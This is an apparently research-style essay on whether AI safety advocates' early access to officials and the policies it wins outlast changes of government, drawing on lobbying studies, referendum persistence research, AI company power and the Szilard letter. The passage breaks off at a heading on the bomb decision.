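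He also argues that legislation leaves gaps that only the executive can fill. The EU's AI Act does not cover military uses or models that a company uses only internally. But he thinks the right choice between the two depends on the country. British prime ministers come from Parliament, and backbenchers can force a government to act, so he thinks the work of ControlAI, a campaign group that has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers, makes sense.

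Green-Lowe wanted advocates to put far more effort into Congress, because a new president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. He also advised them to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, which is impossible with an executive order. But laws take longer to put in place. By his optimistic estimate, a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might have produced working rules by October 2027. Since that support did not exist, he thought advocates might need three years to build it, which would put the first effects on companies in 2030.

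Readers of Green-Lowe's essay argued about whether President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was worth having. One thought that advocates had offered technical proposals to the administration in power, which adopted some of them, and that this was enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a previously neutral issue. Another thought that Republicans opposed whatever Biden had supported, but only weakly. Green-Lowe mostly agreed with the second reader. He said the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to learn the new administration's position.

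He nevertheless considered the order a mistake. He said a company could report that its model seemed risky and then release it anyway, so the order would do little to reduce the danger unless further policies followed. He thought acting without Congress had made those policies harder to pass. A reader replied that the order had made safety testing more visible inside the companies, and that having to report a problem gives a company a strong incentive to reduce it.

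The exchange rests on personal impressions and cannot show what Republicans would have thought if Biden had never signed the order. But Green-Lowe's account suggests that the damage was not permanent. If staff were waiting for instructions from their own side, an advocate they trusted might still have persuaded them.

### What might survive a change of government

The turnover illustration is too harsh in treating the 20 appointees who left as worthless. Former officials still know how their department works and whom to call there. Some will return in more senior posts when their party does, so the advocate's access to them may be suspended rather than lost. But if a crisis comes while they are out of office, they can give her good advice but cannot make the decision. Lobbyists in Washington also tend to earn less after a politician they used to work for leaves office, which suggests that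 clients pay partly for a connection to someone in power.

Contacts in both parties should lose their value more slowly than contacts in one. Suppose one advocate knows 20 legislators in the governing party, and another knows 10 in each of the two main parties. If control changes hands and everyone keeps their seat, the first has no contacts in the new majority and the second has 10. But half of the second advocate's contacts are always out of power, so she gives up some influence now for more security later. Building contacts in both parties works only while both are willing to listen, and it is harder in the executive branch, where appointees mostly come from the president's side.

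An advocate can also use her access to build something that does not depend on her contacts. Leicht thought that AI safety institutes had been the best use of the first period of political attention. Industry resists a new institute much less than a new regulation, and the institute can build expertise and credibility before the next policy window. He warned that an institute becomes vulnerable if a government creates it as part of a more contentious policy or gives it controversial rules to enforce. An advocate who followed this advice would try to get a technical office funded and protected in law, and might have to leave the rules she most wanted for later.

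## The view that leverage belongs to whoever controls the technology

Suppose attackers use an AI model to shut down a hospital network, and the London adviser's contact in the civil service calls her that evening. She can explain how such attacks work and what a new law might do about them. If the model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can find out who was using it and switch the model off. The minister will want to speak to that company even if no one in the department has met its staff.

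People who hold the third view think early meetings matter little compared with control of the models, chips, capital and technical knowledge. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, points out that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. An adviser with good contacts may change a minister's opinion of those decisions, but the companies still make them. The leading companies also understand their technology better than regulators do and could set technical standards that limit what governments can do later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*.

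### Instrumental and structural power

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of business power. Instrumental power comes from means of influence unrelated to what the firm produces, such as lobbying, donations and contacts. Structural power comes from the firm's place in the economy and can work without any lobbying, for example when officials worry about where the firm will invest. A developer gains instrumental power by hiring former officials, and structural power if government departments come to rely on its models. The adviser has only a little instrumental power and no structural power.

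Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, compare a business to a poker player. Structural power is the hand she holds, and instrumental power is everything else, including her poker face and the other players' hope that she will one day give them a job. They add that a firm can use structural power deliberately, by refusing a government's deal. The credibility of the refusal depends on the firm's "outside option", meaning what it would still earn after saying no.

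They tested this on the bank rescues of 2008. American banks lobbied harder and donated more than British ones, so if this instrumental power had decided the outcome, healthy American banks should have got the better deal, but they got the worse one. The US Treasury made all the major banks accept government capital, even healthy banks that did not want the state as a shareholder. Those banks went along because they expected to earn their future profits in America, where regulators could punish them later. In Britain, one large bank that earned most of its revenue abroad refused to take part, and the government's plan for the whole industry failed as a result. Failing banks in both countries took whatever they were offered.

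This is good evidence that contacts can matter less than bargaining position in a crisis, although it comes mainly from two countries. It also shows that a rich and well-connected company can be weak if it depends on one government's market. *Structural Power in Latin America* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, similarly notes that business groups in the region have often failed to block tax increases, and attributes their mixed record to the two kinds of power together.

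Large technology companies have both kinds. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) applies Kingdon's framework to generative AI. The National University of Singapore's *Big tech doesn’t just build the tools, it shapes the rules* reports that Taeihagh and his colleagues call these companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they are active in all of Kingdon's streams at once.

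### How market power becomes political power

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a chapter written for the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains how companies might acquire this power over time. Officials cannot write good rules until they know what harm AI does, and they learn most of that by watching people use it. They therefore have to let the industry grow, but growth also gives companies political power, because politicians respond to anyone who can deliver votes. Callander lists four things that help an industry deliver them: the number of voters who work in it or supply it, public sympathy, money, and having its voters in places where the electoral system gives them more influence. By the time officials know which rules they want, the industry may be strong enough to block those rules.

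Slowing the industry down would not necessarily help officials regulate it. Suppose officials need to see 100 million people use AI before they know what rules to write, and companies can block new rules once they have 80 million users. The companies will be able to block rules before officials know what to write, whether that growth takes two years or ten. Officials could do better by learning in ways that don't depend on widespread use, such as testing models before release, as UK AISI does, though Callander thinks such learning is limited.

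His own remedies mostly leave growth alone and are meant to keep market power from turning into political power. Legislators could give responsibility for AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the companies are strong. He asks how finance would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s. He accepts that companies might capture such an agency. Another option is to keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts that employ many people and have the public's sympathy.

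Callander also argues that the first companies to enter a market are the first to enter politics. If a newcomer threatens them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. The newcomer expects this, so it copies the established approach and competes on the same terms. The industry may then stay with whatever technology it happened to try first. For example, a safety standard written around large language models could shut out a system that works on different principles, even if that system is safer. Callander sees some benefit when companies stick with a technology because practice has made them good at it, but none when they do so for political reasons.

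The chapter is a verbal argument with no equations or data. It assumes that the policymaker wants to serve the public, that officials learn about a technology mainly from its use, and that companies will use their political power against rivals as well as regulators. Its one example of a new industry buying influence is cryptocurrency, whose companies became the largest political donors in the 2024 American elections. Callander does not test whether AI companies have bought influence in the same way or whether any AI standard has kept out a better technology.

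AI companies may also lack one of his four ingredients. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that prefers private governance to regulation, cites a Pew poll in which 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25 per cent rated its benefits as high.

If Callander is right, advocates have good reason to act early, when the companies are weakest. The London adviser's 2021 contacts would have been valuable if they had led to a law or a well-designed agency within a couple of years, but if they led only to more meetings, the companies would have become more influential than she was.

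### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Control of the technology may also affect whose ideas legislators adopt. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The hearings produced about 15 hours of testimony on general rules for AI, journalism, election deepfakes and the experiences of insiders. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages of one to six lines by the assumptions about AI in them.

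Leach identified three assumptions that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were building it in line with American values, in competition with China. In her view, these assumptions made present harms seem worth tolerating and strict regulation seem impossible or un-American.

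Some of Leach's examples are persuasive. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, gave both as examples of AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. But Leach also pairs a remark by Nvidia's William Dally, that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have got the idea from Dally's testimony. Senators may have held some of these assumptions before the hearings.

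Industry's share of the witnesses is also less clear than Leach suggests. She says that industry supplied ten of the sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 people. It classes eight as technology industry alone, which is 38 per cent, or 62 per cent with the five who had mixed or former industry ties. Three of the eight ran start-ups and testified about deepfakes, so they hardly represented the frontier developers.

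AI safety advocates also had access to these hearings. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, testified at the second, a few months after signing an open letter that asked companies to pause training their most powerful systems. Blumenthal, the senator in charge, said there that he did not expect a pause, because AI had become a gold rush. Bengio and Russell had not changed his mind. This fits the view that leverage comes from controlling the technology, but it would also fit if Blumenthal simply thought a pause was impractical.

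### Governments can coerce companies

Companies control the technology, but governments can give them orders. Taeihagh and his colleagues found fewer clashes between companies and governments than they had expected, though their paper appeared before the confrontations of 2026. Fried describes one from that June in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the American government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

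The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to let officials use future models before their release. OpenAI also agreed to the administration's request to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages.

The British bank could resist in 2008 because it earned most of its money abroad. Anthropic's foreign customers gave it no such protection because the order targeted them. An American developer therefore has a poor outside option when it negotiates with Washington. It has a better one when it negotiates with London or Paris, because those governments can close their own markets but cannot stop it from selling in the United States. A French government advisory council called the shutdown "the materialization of the kill switch". On this view, the London adviser has the further problem that even the officials she knows may have little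 leverage over the companies.

Governments depend on companies as well. Fried argues that once a state relies on a supplier's service, the supplier's ability to suspend it becomes leverage, and thinks this was the underlying issue in the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic over military uses. *Infrastructural Capture*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, contends that the American government already performs core executive functions through private digital systems. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel describe how states and companies can strengthen as well as weaken each other, and reject the usual view that one side's gain is the other's loss.

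Coercion also makes independent advice more valuable. A government that can impose conditions on a developer still needs to know which conditions would reduce the danger, and the developer has an interest in recommending mild ones. Callander cites work he co-wrote showing that policymakers struggle to get information about harms from companies that hope to profit. An adviser who understands the models could help, provided she has enough access to them to give informed advice.

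### Companies disagree

AI companies also have different interests. At the Senate hearings, IBM's representative asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, while Altman wanted new laws to spare smaller companies and open-source models. Researchers quoted by Leach say that nearly every AI start-up and research lab relies on computers owned by Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Those three companies also build AI models, so many developers depend on their competitors.

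Because of such divisions, an outside advocate may find one company willing to support a rule that its rivals oppose. Callander hopes that companies competing for political influence will tell officials more about the technology. That hope is in tension with his earlier work, which found that market competition makes it harder to get information about harms from companies.

Disagreement does not always weaken an industry. *Politics in the Interest of Capital* (2016), an article on the bank rescues, concludes that disorganisation helped the financial industry leave the government with the burden of stabilising the economy. If AI developers could not agree on who should pay to contain a dangerous model, a government that had to act quickly might end up paying.

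### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think AI safety advocates have helped the companies they worry about. Regulatory capture occurs when companies come to steer the rules meant to restrain them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives several reasons to expect it in AI: the technology changes quickly, regulators know less than companies do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

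R Street bases its version of the charge on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". The name refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. R Street casts AI advocates as the Baptists, whose warnings make regulation popular, and the leading developers as the bootleggers, who then use their expertise and contacts to shape the details.

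The developers gain if the rules cost their rivals a larger share of revenue. If a licensing scheme cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

R Street accepts that many advocates are sincere, and its argument does not require a secret agreement. It gives early access an important role because officials know little about a new technology, so advocates who meet them repeatedly can make their own account of the problem seem like the natural one.

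This account of the incentives is plausible, but R Street names no AI law that has increased a leading developer's market share. It describes a still-open market in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. It concludes that private bodies should govern AI instead, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that regulated firms would shape a central regulator's rules. Yet Callander's first movers could presumably shape private standards too.

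Advocates can reply that they have asked for rules aimed at the largest developers. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* describes the negotiations over the EU's AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. Policymakers had little time and little evidence about general-purpose models, so they consulted the AI safety community, which had followed OpenAI and similar companies for years. The advocates suggested extra duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation. The final law set the threshold at 10^25 operations. At the time, only the most advanced models met it, so small rivals did not face the extra duties, which include adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

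That is close to the opposite of raising rivals' costs, at least at first. If the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow, later entrants will cross it too. Boine's account also supports a milder version of the charge. The advocates mostly shared the developers' belief that more computation leads to more capable and eventually more dangerous systems, an idea OpenAI researchers had formalised in 2020. A rule based on that belief can miss harm from smaller models, such as companion chatbots with which teenagers form emotional relationships.

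The same episode counts against the idea that only those who control the technology have leverage, because people without models of their own apparently supplied a central test in a major law. Boine cites no records of the consultation, so it is hard to say how much credit these people deserve.

Another reply is that companies often gain more from having no rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that opponents of regulation have used in earlier policy debates. It also criticises an article calling for more evidence before regulation. Five of that article's seventeen authors had not disclosed their ties to companies. If companies want delay, advocates who pressed for early rules were working against them. But a company can oppose a bill and, if it looks likely to pass, still lobby for exemptions that favour it over its rivals. An advocate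 who helped to start the bill would need to keep her access long enough to notice those exemptions.

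## Whether access, and the policy it wins, outlives the officials who gave it

The three views disagree partly about things researchers can count. Economists and political scientists have measured who gets a meeting in Congress, what clients pay a lobbyist after her old boss leaves office, and how many policies are still in force decades after a close vote. None of this work is about AI, and most of it is about the United States, where a 1995 law requires lobbyists to report their clients and fees.

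### Donors and meetings in Congress

Politicians often meet their donors, but they might have met them without the donations, because donors may give to politicians who already agree with them. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment in the summer of 2013, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked for meetings with 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, who had not yet sponsored the bill. About a dozen of the group's members in each district had agreed to attend, all of them political donors.

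The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three that were similar in ideology, seniority and several other characteristics, then picked one office from each group at random. The scheduler in that office received an email asking for a meeting with "local campaign donors". The schedulers in the other two offices received the same email with "local constituents" in place of "local campaign donors".

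The two kinds of email were about equally likely to produce a meeting of some sort. But 12.5 per cent of the offices that heard about donors (8 of 64) sent the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 per cent of the others (3 of 127). When the next rank of senior staff is included, the figures are 18.8 and 5.5 per cent. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, but the first is based on so few meetings that the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger than fivefold.

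The emails did not say that the donors had given to the politician in question. Strangers got access to more senior people simply for being donors, which is discouraging for an adviser who has spent years getting to know junior staff. But the experiment did not include anyone the offices already trusted, so it cannot show whether donors get better access than people with long relationships there.

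The study also provides very little evidence about influence. Nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of them had never replied to the email. Congress did not vote on the bill. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez looked for a similar donor advantage in how American municipalities handled freedom of information requests and found no evidence of one (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). The two results are compatible because officials are legally required to answer such requests but can choose whether to meet a campaign group.

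Kalla and Broockman also cite a finding that when legislators lose a seat on a committee, the companies that committee regulates tend to give them less money. Companies would have less reason to cut back so soon if they expected past donations to help them for years.

### What lobbyists lose when a senator leaves

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, measured the value of a lost contact more directly. Using reports that lobbying firms filed between 1998 and 2008, they tracked lobbyists who had previously worked for a member of Congress. They examined how these lobbyists' revenue changed when their former employer left Congress, usually by retiring or losing an election. Of the lobbyists whose former employer left, 88 had worked for a senator and 145 for a member of the House.

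The study compared each lobbyist's revenue after their old boss left office with what the same person had earned before, and with the revenue of lobbyists whose old bosses belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed. This addresses the objection that well-connected lobbyists may just be better at the job, because a senator's retirement doesn't change a lobbyist's ability.

When a senator left office, it cut the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator by 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year for the median former staffer, whose contracts brought in $760,000. Revenue had not been falling beforehand. It dropped in the first six months after the senator left, recovered slightly, and was still 20 per cent lower after three years. Some lobbyists also left the industry, and those who lost most had the strongest reason to quit, so the average may understate the damage.

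Losing a member of the House had no clear effect on lobbyists' revenue on average. The effect depended on how powerful the politician had been. Lobbyists lost 36 per cent of their revenue if the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31 per cent if he or she sat on Appropriations, which controls spending. They had no detectable loss if the politician sat on none of the main money committees.

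Blanes i Vidal and colleagues conclude that political connections are "a perishable asset". This is good evidence that early access fades, but the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue after a former employer left office. Some of that revenue surely came from expertise and some from other contacts, since the study tracked only the tie to the former employer. If an adviser lost the same share of her remaining access with each official's departure, three departures would leave her with 44 per cent of her original access (0.76 cubed).

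Revenue is also an indirect measure. It shows what clients were willing to pay for a connection, and the researchers had no direct evidence that the clients got better policy in return.

### Contacts and expertise

In surveys from the 1980s and 1990s, Washington lobbyists tended to say that their knowledge of policy mattered more than whom they knew, which is also what they would want people to think. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied what lobbyists did instead of asking them.

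Bertrand and colleagues found that when members of Congress moved to new committees, lobbyists followed them. For example, a lobbyist close to a senator who moved from a health committee to a defence committee would start working on defence. This suggests that clients pay lobbyists at least partly for their relationships with politicians, since a lobbyist paid only for her knowledge of health policy would keep working on health. The researchers also found a group of experts to whom even politicians of the opposite party listened, but connections brought lobbyists extra money more consistently than expertise did. In a 2011 draft, they had called the premium for connections considerably larger than the premium for expertise.

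The London adviser works only on AI, so she cannot do what those lobbyists did. If her civil servant moves to the transport department, a commercial lobbyist in her place could take on a railway company as a client. An advocate with a single cause therefore loses more when a contact changes jobs than a lobbying firm with many clients does. She would do better to become one of the experts whom both parties consult, because she should then lose less access when the government changes.

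The higher price of connections is also a poor guide to what she needs. Large companies already have staff who understand their industry, so they hire lobbyists mainly for contacts. Officials dealing with a new technology may instead lack knowledge. But Logeart's results from EU lobbying favour connections, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument.

### How often lobbying changes policy

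Even lasting access is worth little if lobbying rarely changes anything. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) reports the largest attempt to find out how often it does, a study of 98 issues. According to UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides, gathered public information on 2,221 major players, and followed the issues for four years to see who won.

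Sixty per cent of the campaigns studied in *Lobbying and Policy Change* failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. These findings are compatible with Kalla and Broockman's experiment. Money can help secure a meeting with a chief of staff without determining what Congress does afterwards, and on most important issues both sides have allies with money.

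By contrast, a commentator at the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, called the same 40 per cent success rate astonishing, given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. He has a point, but that is the share of campaigns that succeeded, and a campaign usually has many members. A funder who pays for one more adviser needs to know how often that adviser turns a failure into a success, which must be much less than 40 per cent of the time.

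The main obstacle was existing policy. Groups defending the status quo usually had an easy time and often did not even need to mobilise, according to a book review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Marie Hojnacki, who co-wrote the book, told the magazine Pacific Standard in *K Street and the Status Quo* that every new administration underestimates how hard the status quo is to change.

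In 2021 there were hardly any rules on AI, so this bias toward the status quo helped the companies. Once an advocate gets a law passed, the bias helps her instead, because her opponents have the difficult task of changing the law. Her funder has a strong interest in how long that advantage lasts.

### What happened after close referendums

The useful measure here is counterfactual persistence, which is how much more likely a policy is to be in force years later because a government adopted it earlier. It is hard to estimate because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive. Comparing all the laws that passed with all the bills that failed would mostly show which policies were popular.

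The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found a way around this problem while at Stanford. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces his summary in *Persistence in policy* (2023). He traced the history of more than 800 policies that had passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points in American state referendums since 1900. His method, regression discontinuity, compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it.

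Suppose two similar states vote on almost identical proposals to make shops take back empty bottles. The proposal passes in one state with 50.3 per cent of the vote and fails in the other with 49.7 per cent. If a million people vote in each, the results differ by 6,000 yes votes, which bad weather or a confusingly worded ballot paper could explain. So voters in the two states probably wanted the policy about equally, but only one state got it. If the two states' policies still differ 50 years later, the vote itself is the most likely reason.

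One pair of states would prove little, since either might have changed its mind for reasons of its own. With 100 such pairs, the differences should roughly cancel out. In round numbers, Freitas-Groff found that after a century about 80 out of 100 barely successful proposals were in force, and so were about 40 out of 100 that had barely failed, because somebody had got them adopted later. Passage therefore made the difference in about 40 cases out of 100:

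counterfactual persistence = share in force if passed − share in force if failed = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

A researcher plots the share of policies in force against the share of the vote they received, fits a line on each side of the threshold, and measures the jump between the two lines at the threshold. The method works only if nobody can control the result precisely enough to push the better proposals just over the threshold. That assumption is reasonable for a secret ballot with many thousands of voters, but less reasonable for a vote in a small committee, where the chair can count likely votes beforehand and withdraw a motion that is going to lose.

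Freitas-Groff estimated that passing a referendum made the policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. The gap between passed and failed proposals narrowed in the first few years or decades, as many of the failed ones passed later, and then almost stopped narrowing. Charities that fund such campaigns had typically assumed that a victory adds about five years of the policy. Based on his estimates, the average is probably at least 100 years, though this depends on extrapolating beyond the period he could observe.

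The pattern was similar for left-wing and right-wing policies and across subjects. Policies with large effects on state budgets persisted about as well as minor ones, so trivial laws that nobody bothered to repeal do not explain the result. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of Congressional legislation and of referendums abroad.

Losing is less final in some fields. When voters reject a local proposal to pay for land conservation, its campaigners often try again, and quite often they win. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) used the same method to study these votes in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*. They found that places that narrowly rejected a proposal later passed about 0.28 more such referendums, on average, than places that narrowly approved one.

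Policy may also be less stable now than it was for most of the century Freitas-Groff studied. Caughey, Warshaw and Xu (2017) applied regression discontinuity to state government elections between 1936 and 2014 and found that the effect of party control on policy had roughly doubled in recent decades. A change of government may therefore put more policies at risk than it did in 1950.

These estimates give a rough value for access, at least in an invented case. Suppose an advocate's access raises the chance that a law passes from 50 to 55 per cent, and passage raises the chance that the law is in force 20 years later by 40 percentage points. Her access then raises the chance of having the law in 20 years by 2 percentage points (0.05 × 0.4). That could be worth the effort if the law matters enough, and it does not depend on her still knowing any officials by then.

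The calculation would look worse for a policy that was going to become popular anyway. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff found that proposals with more than 55 per cent support had about a quarter less counterfactual persistence after a century, because they were more likely to pass later if they failed the first time. Some AI safety advocates expect a crisis to turn the public in their favour. If they are right, a frightened government would pass some of the laws they could win early anyway. Winning those laws early would still help in the years before the crisis, and might save lives during it.

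### Why a low repeal rate can mislead

Repeal rates provide only half of the comparison needed to judge how long policies last, although they are the usual measure and political scientists have good data on them.

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Sharece Thrower studied how long American executive orders from 1937 to 2013 lasted. She found that presidents are more likely to revoke an order the further their politics are from those of the president who issued it. This fits some advocates' fears of partisan backlash. Yet Freitas-Groff notes that research on executive orders has found even lower repeal rates than he found for referendums. Many orders deal with routine administration, and a new president has higher priorities than finding and revoking them.

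He also points out that such a rate does not show what would have happened without the order. Suppose presidents issue 100 orders and 85 are still in force 20 years later, but later presidents would have issued 75 equivalent orders anyway. The original orders then account for only 10 of the 85. Their counterfactual persistence is 10 percentage points, a quarter of what Freitas-Groff found for referendums, even though the orders survived slightly more often than the referendum policies did.

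A high rate of abolition can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the creation of an agency seem to matter less than it does. David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), examined the agencies that the American government created between 1946 and 1997 and found that it had since abolished 62 per cent of them. Political turnover was one of the main causes. Creating an AI agency could still make a lasting difference, because creating any agency takes unusual effort and a government that misses its chance may not get another. If only 3 in 100 of the agencies Lewis studied would have come into existence some other way, the 38 per cent survival rate would mean a counterfactual persistence of 35 points.

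The 75 orders and the 3 agencies are guesses, chosen to show that the more fragile kind of policy can have the larger lasting effect. Nobody seems to have measured the real numbers. That would be hard because presidents do not issue orders by narrow public votes, so there is no ready set of orders that almost happened.

### What makes a policy hard to undo

Path dependence is the usual explanation for why some policies last. An early choice makes some later choices easier and others harder, so two governments that want the same things can end up with different policies because they started differently. Callander gives the example of an industry that sticks with whatever technology it tried first. For public policy, four features matter most.

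- Beneficiaries will defend a policy if they know what they would lose. Pensioners notice a cut in their pensions. The beneficiaries of a rule on testing AI models are the people who would otherwise have suffered some accident, and they do not know who they are.
- Staff have jobs to protect, and they acquire skills that other departments come to rely on. An institute with 100 specialists who test models is harder to close than a paragraph in a strategy is to delete.
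- Companies may have spent money on complying. A developer that has already built a testing team saves less from repeal than it would have saved by avoiding the rule in the first place, and it may want its rivals to bear the same cost.
- Opponents may need the agreement of several institutions. These are the policy's veto points. In the United States, repealing a law usually takes the House, the Senate and the president, and a minority of senators can often block the attempt.

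Even in a crude model, veto points greatly improve a policy's chance of surviving. Suppose that each term, each of the three institutions independently has an even chance of wanting to repeal a policy. All three will want repeal one time in eight, while a president who can act alone will repeal the policy one time in two. Over three terms, a law would have a 67 per cent chance of surviving and an executive order about 13 per cent. The real gap is smaller, because a president's party often controls Congress too and presidents leave most orders in place.

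Freitas-Groff's evidence fits poorly with part of this theory. He found no sign that policies built up their own support over time or that people changed their minds after living with them. A decline in salience fitted the data best. A proposal tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest later returns to normal. Most policies then stay as they are, whether or not they passed, because few people are still thinking about them. Persistence was lower for policies that had received more news coverage before the election season and for those that directly affected more people.

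If policies last because they gain defenders, an AI institute founded in 2023 should become more secure every year. If they last because people stop paying attention, it will be secure only until people start paying attention again. Attention to AI has grown enormously since 2021, whereas attention to the typical referendum subject fell. So 40 percentage points is probably too optimistic for an early AI policy, although Freitas-Groff describes the effect of later interest as modest.

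Renewed attention need not lead to repeal. A minister who reconsiders a rule on testing models the week after a serious cyberattack is more likely to tighten it than to scrap it. The policy would then survive, but its counterfactual persistence would increase little, since the same minister would probably have written such a rule without the earlier one. The early policy might still matter by bringing the new rule sooner, or by providing definitions to copy and staff who already knew how to test a model. Freitas-Groff's measure would miss most of this because he recorded only whether a policy or some version of it was in force, so a hurried version and a careful one would both count.

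### Executive orders and voluntary agreements

Most of these findings concern laws passed by voters or legislators, whereas much early AI policy took the form of executive orders and promises by companies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months. One case cannot show how often orders end this early, but this was a prominent order on a subject the two parties had begun to dispute, and in Thrower's terms the next president was ideologically far from Biden.

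An order may still have effects after a president revokes it, because officials may have hired specialists and companies may have changed how they test their models. Staff and sunk costs like these contribute to path dependence, but here no veto points protect them. The specialists can leave and the companies can drop the tests, so the effects are likely to fade unless somebody in the new administration wants them. An AI safety institute can also survive under a new name with a different purpose, as the British and American ones did in 2025. A researcher would probably count both institutes as having lasted, but an advocate who cared about their original purpose might not.

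AI rules are also easy to adjust. A government can raise the computation threshold at which duties begin, or ask for a summary instead of a full report. Freitas-Groff found hints that policies persist less when politicians can adjust them by degrees. In Congress, bills that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and something similar happened with taxes. Advocates who lose a vote on an AI bill may therefore get part of it later, while those who win may see the rule weakened without a repeal. Even an unchanged threshold can become useless if developers become able to train dangerous models with less computation than the law assumed. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that a policy can stop mattering while it remains in force.

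Voluntary agreements are the hardest to fit into this research because they often have no clear end date. A company can abandon a promise without a vote, or keep to its wording while doing less. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, discussing why connections are valuable, observe that political bargains that can't be formally enforced have to depend on reputation, trust and overlapping social networks. An AI company's promise to let officials test its models is such a bargain. If the official who negotiated it and the executive who made it both leave their jobs, their successors may feel much less bound by it. A promise that an advocate obtained through access may therefore last about as long as the access did.

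## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power after the danger was recognised

The history of American physicists follows one group of experts through decades of changing governments. A study of close votes cannot do this, though it can measure how long an average policy lasts. The physicists warned a president about atomic weapons before any existed, built the first ones, and then spent decades asking governments to control them. Civilian nuclear power is a useful second case because the people with early access wanted to promote the technology. They lost control of policy in the 1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island.

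### The letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London in 1933, secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. By the summer of 1939 he was living in New York and feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, and in October an economist who knew Roosevelt delivered it to him. The letter requested access by suggesting a permanent contact between the administration and the physicists working on chain reactions.

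Roosevelt responded by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons*, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Katja Grace checked this account in a case study for MIRI, which wanted to know whether someone who foresaw a dangerous technology had managed to reduce the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions and notes that nobody had separately vetted them. She agreed that the letter prompted the committee, but concluded that the committee did not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work. Its first grant was only $6,000. The programme grew quickly from late 1941, after British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible and Roosevelt's science administrators took up the idea.

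Grace also judged Szilard's other efforts to be a mixed success. Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, but his patent did not keep the idea secret or interest the military. He had more success persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France declined to withhold a paper on fission. Its publication led several countries to start weapons programmes. Grace thought Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

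So acting early achieved less than people usually assume. Szilard had excellent foresight and reached the president, yet the decision to start the Manhattan Project came two years later and depended mostly on other people. The committee's money kept some useful experiments going in the meantime, but that was a much smaller benefit.

### The decision to use the bomb

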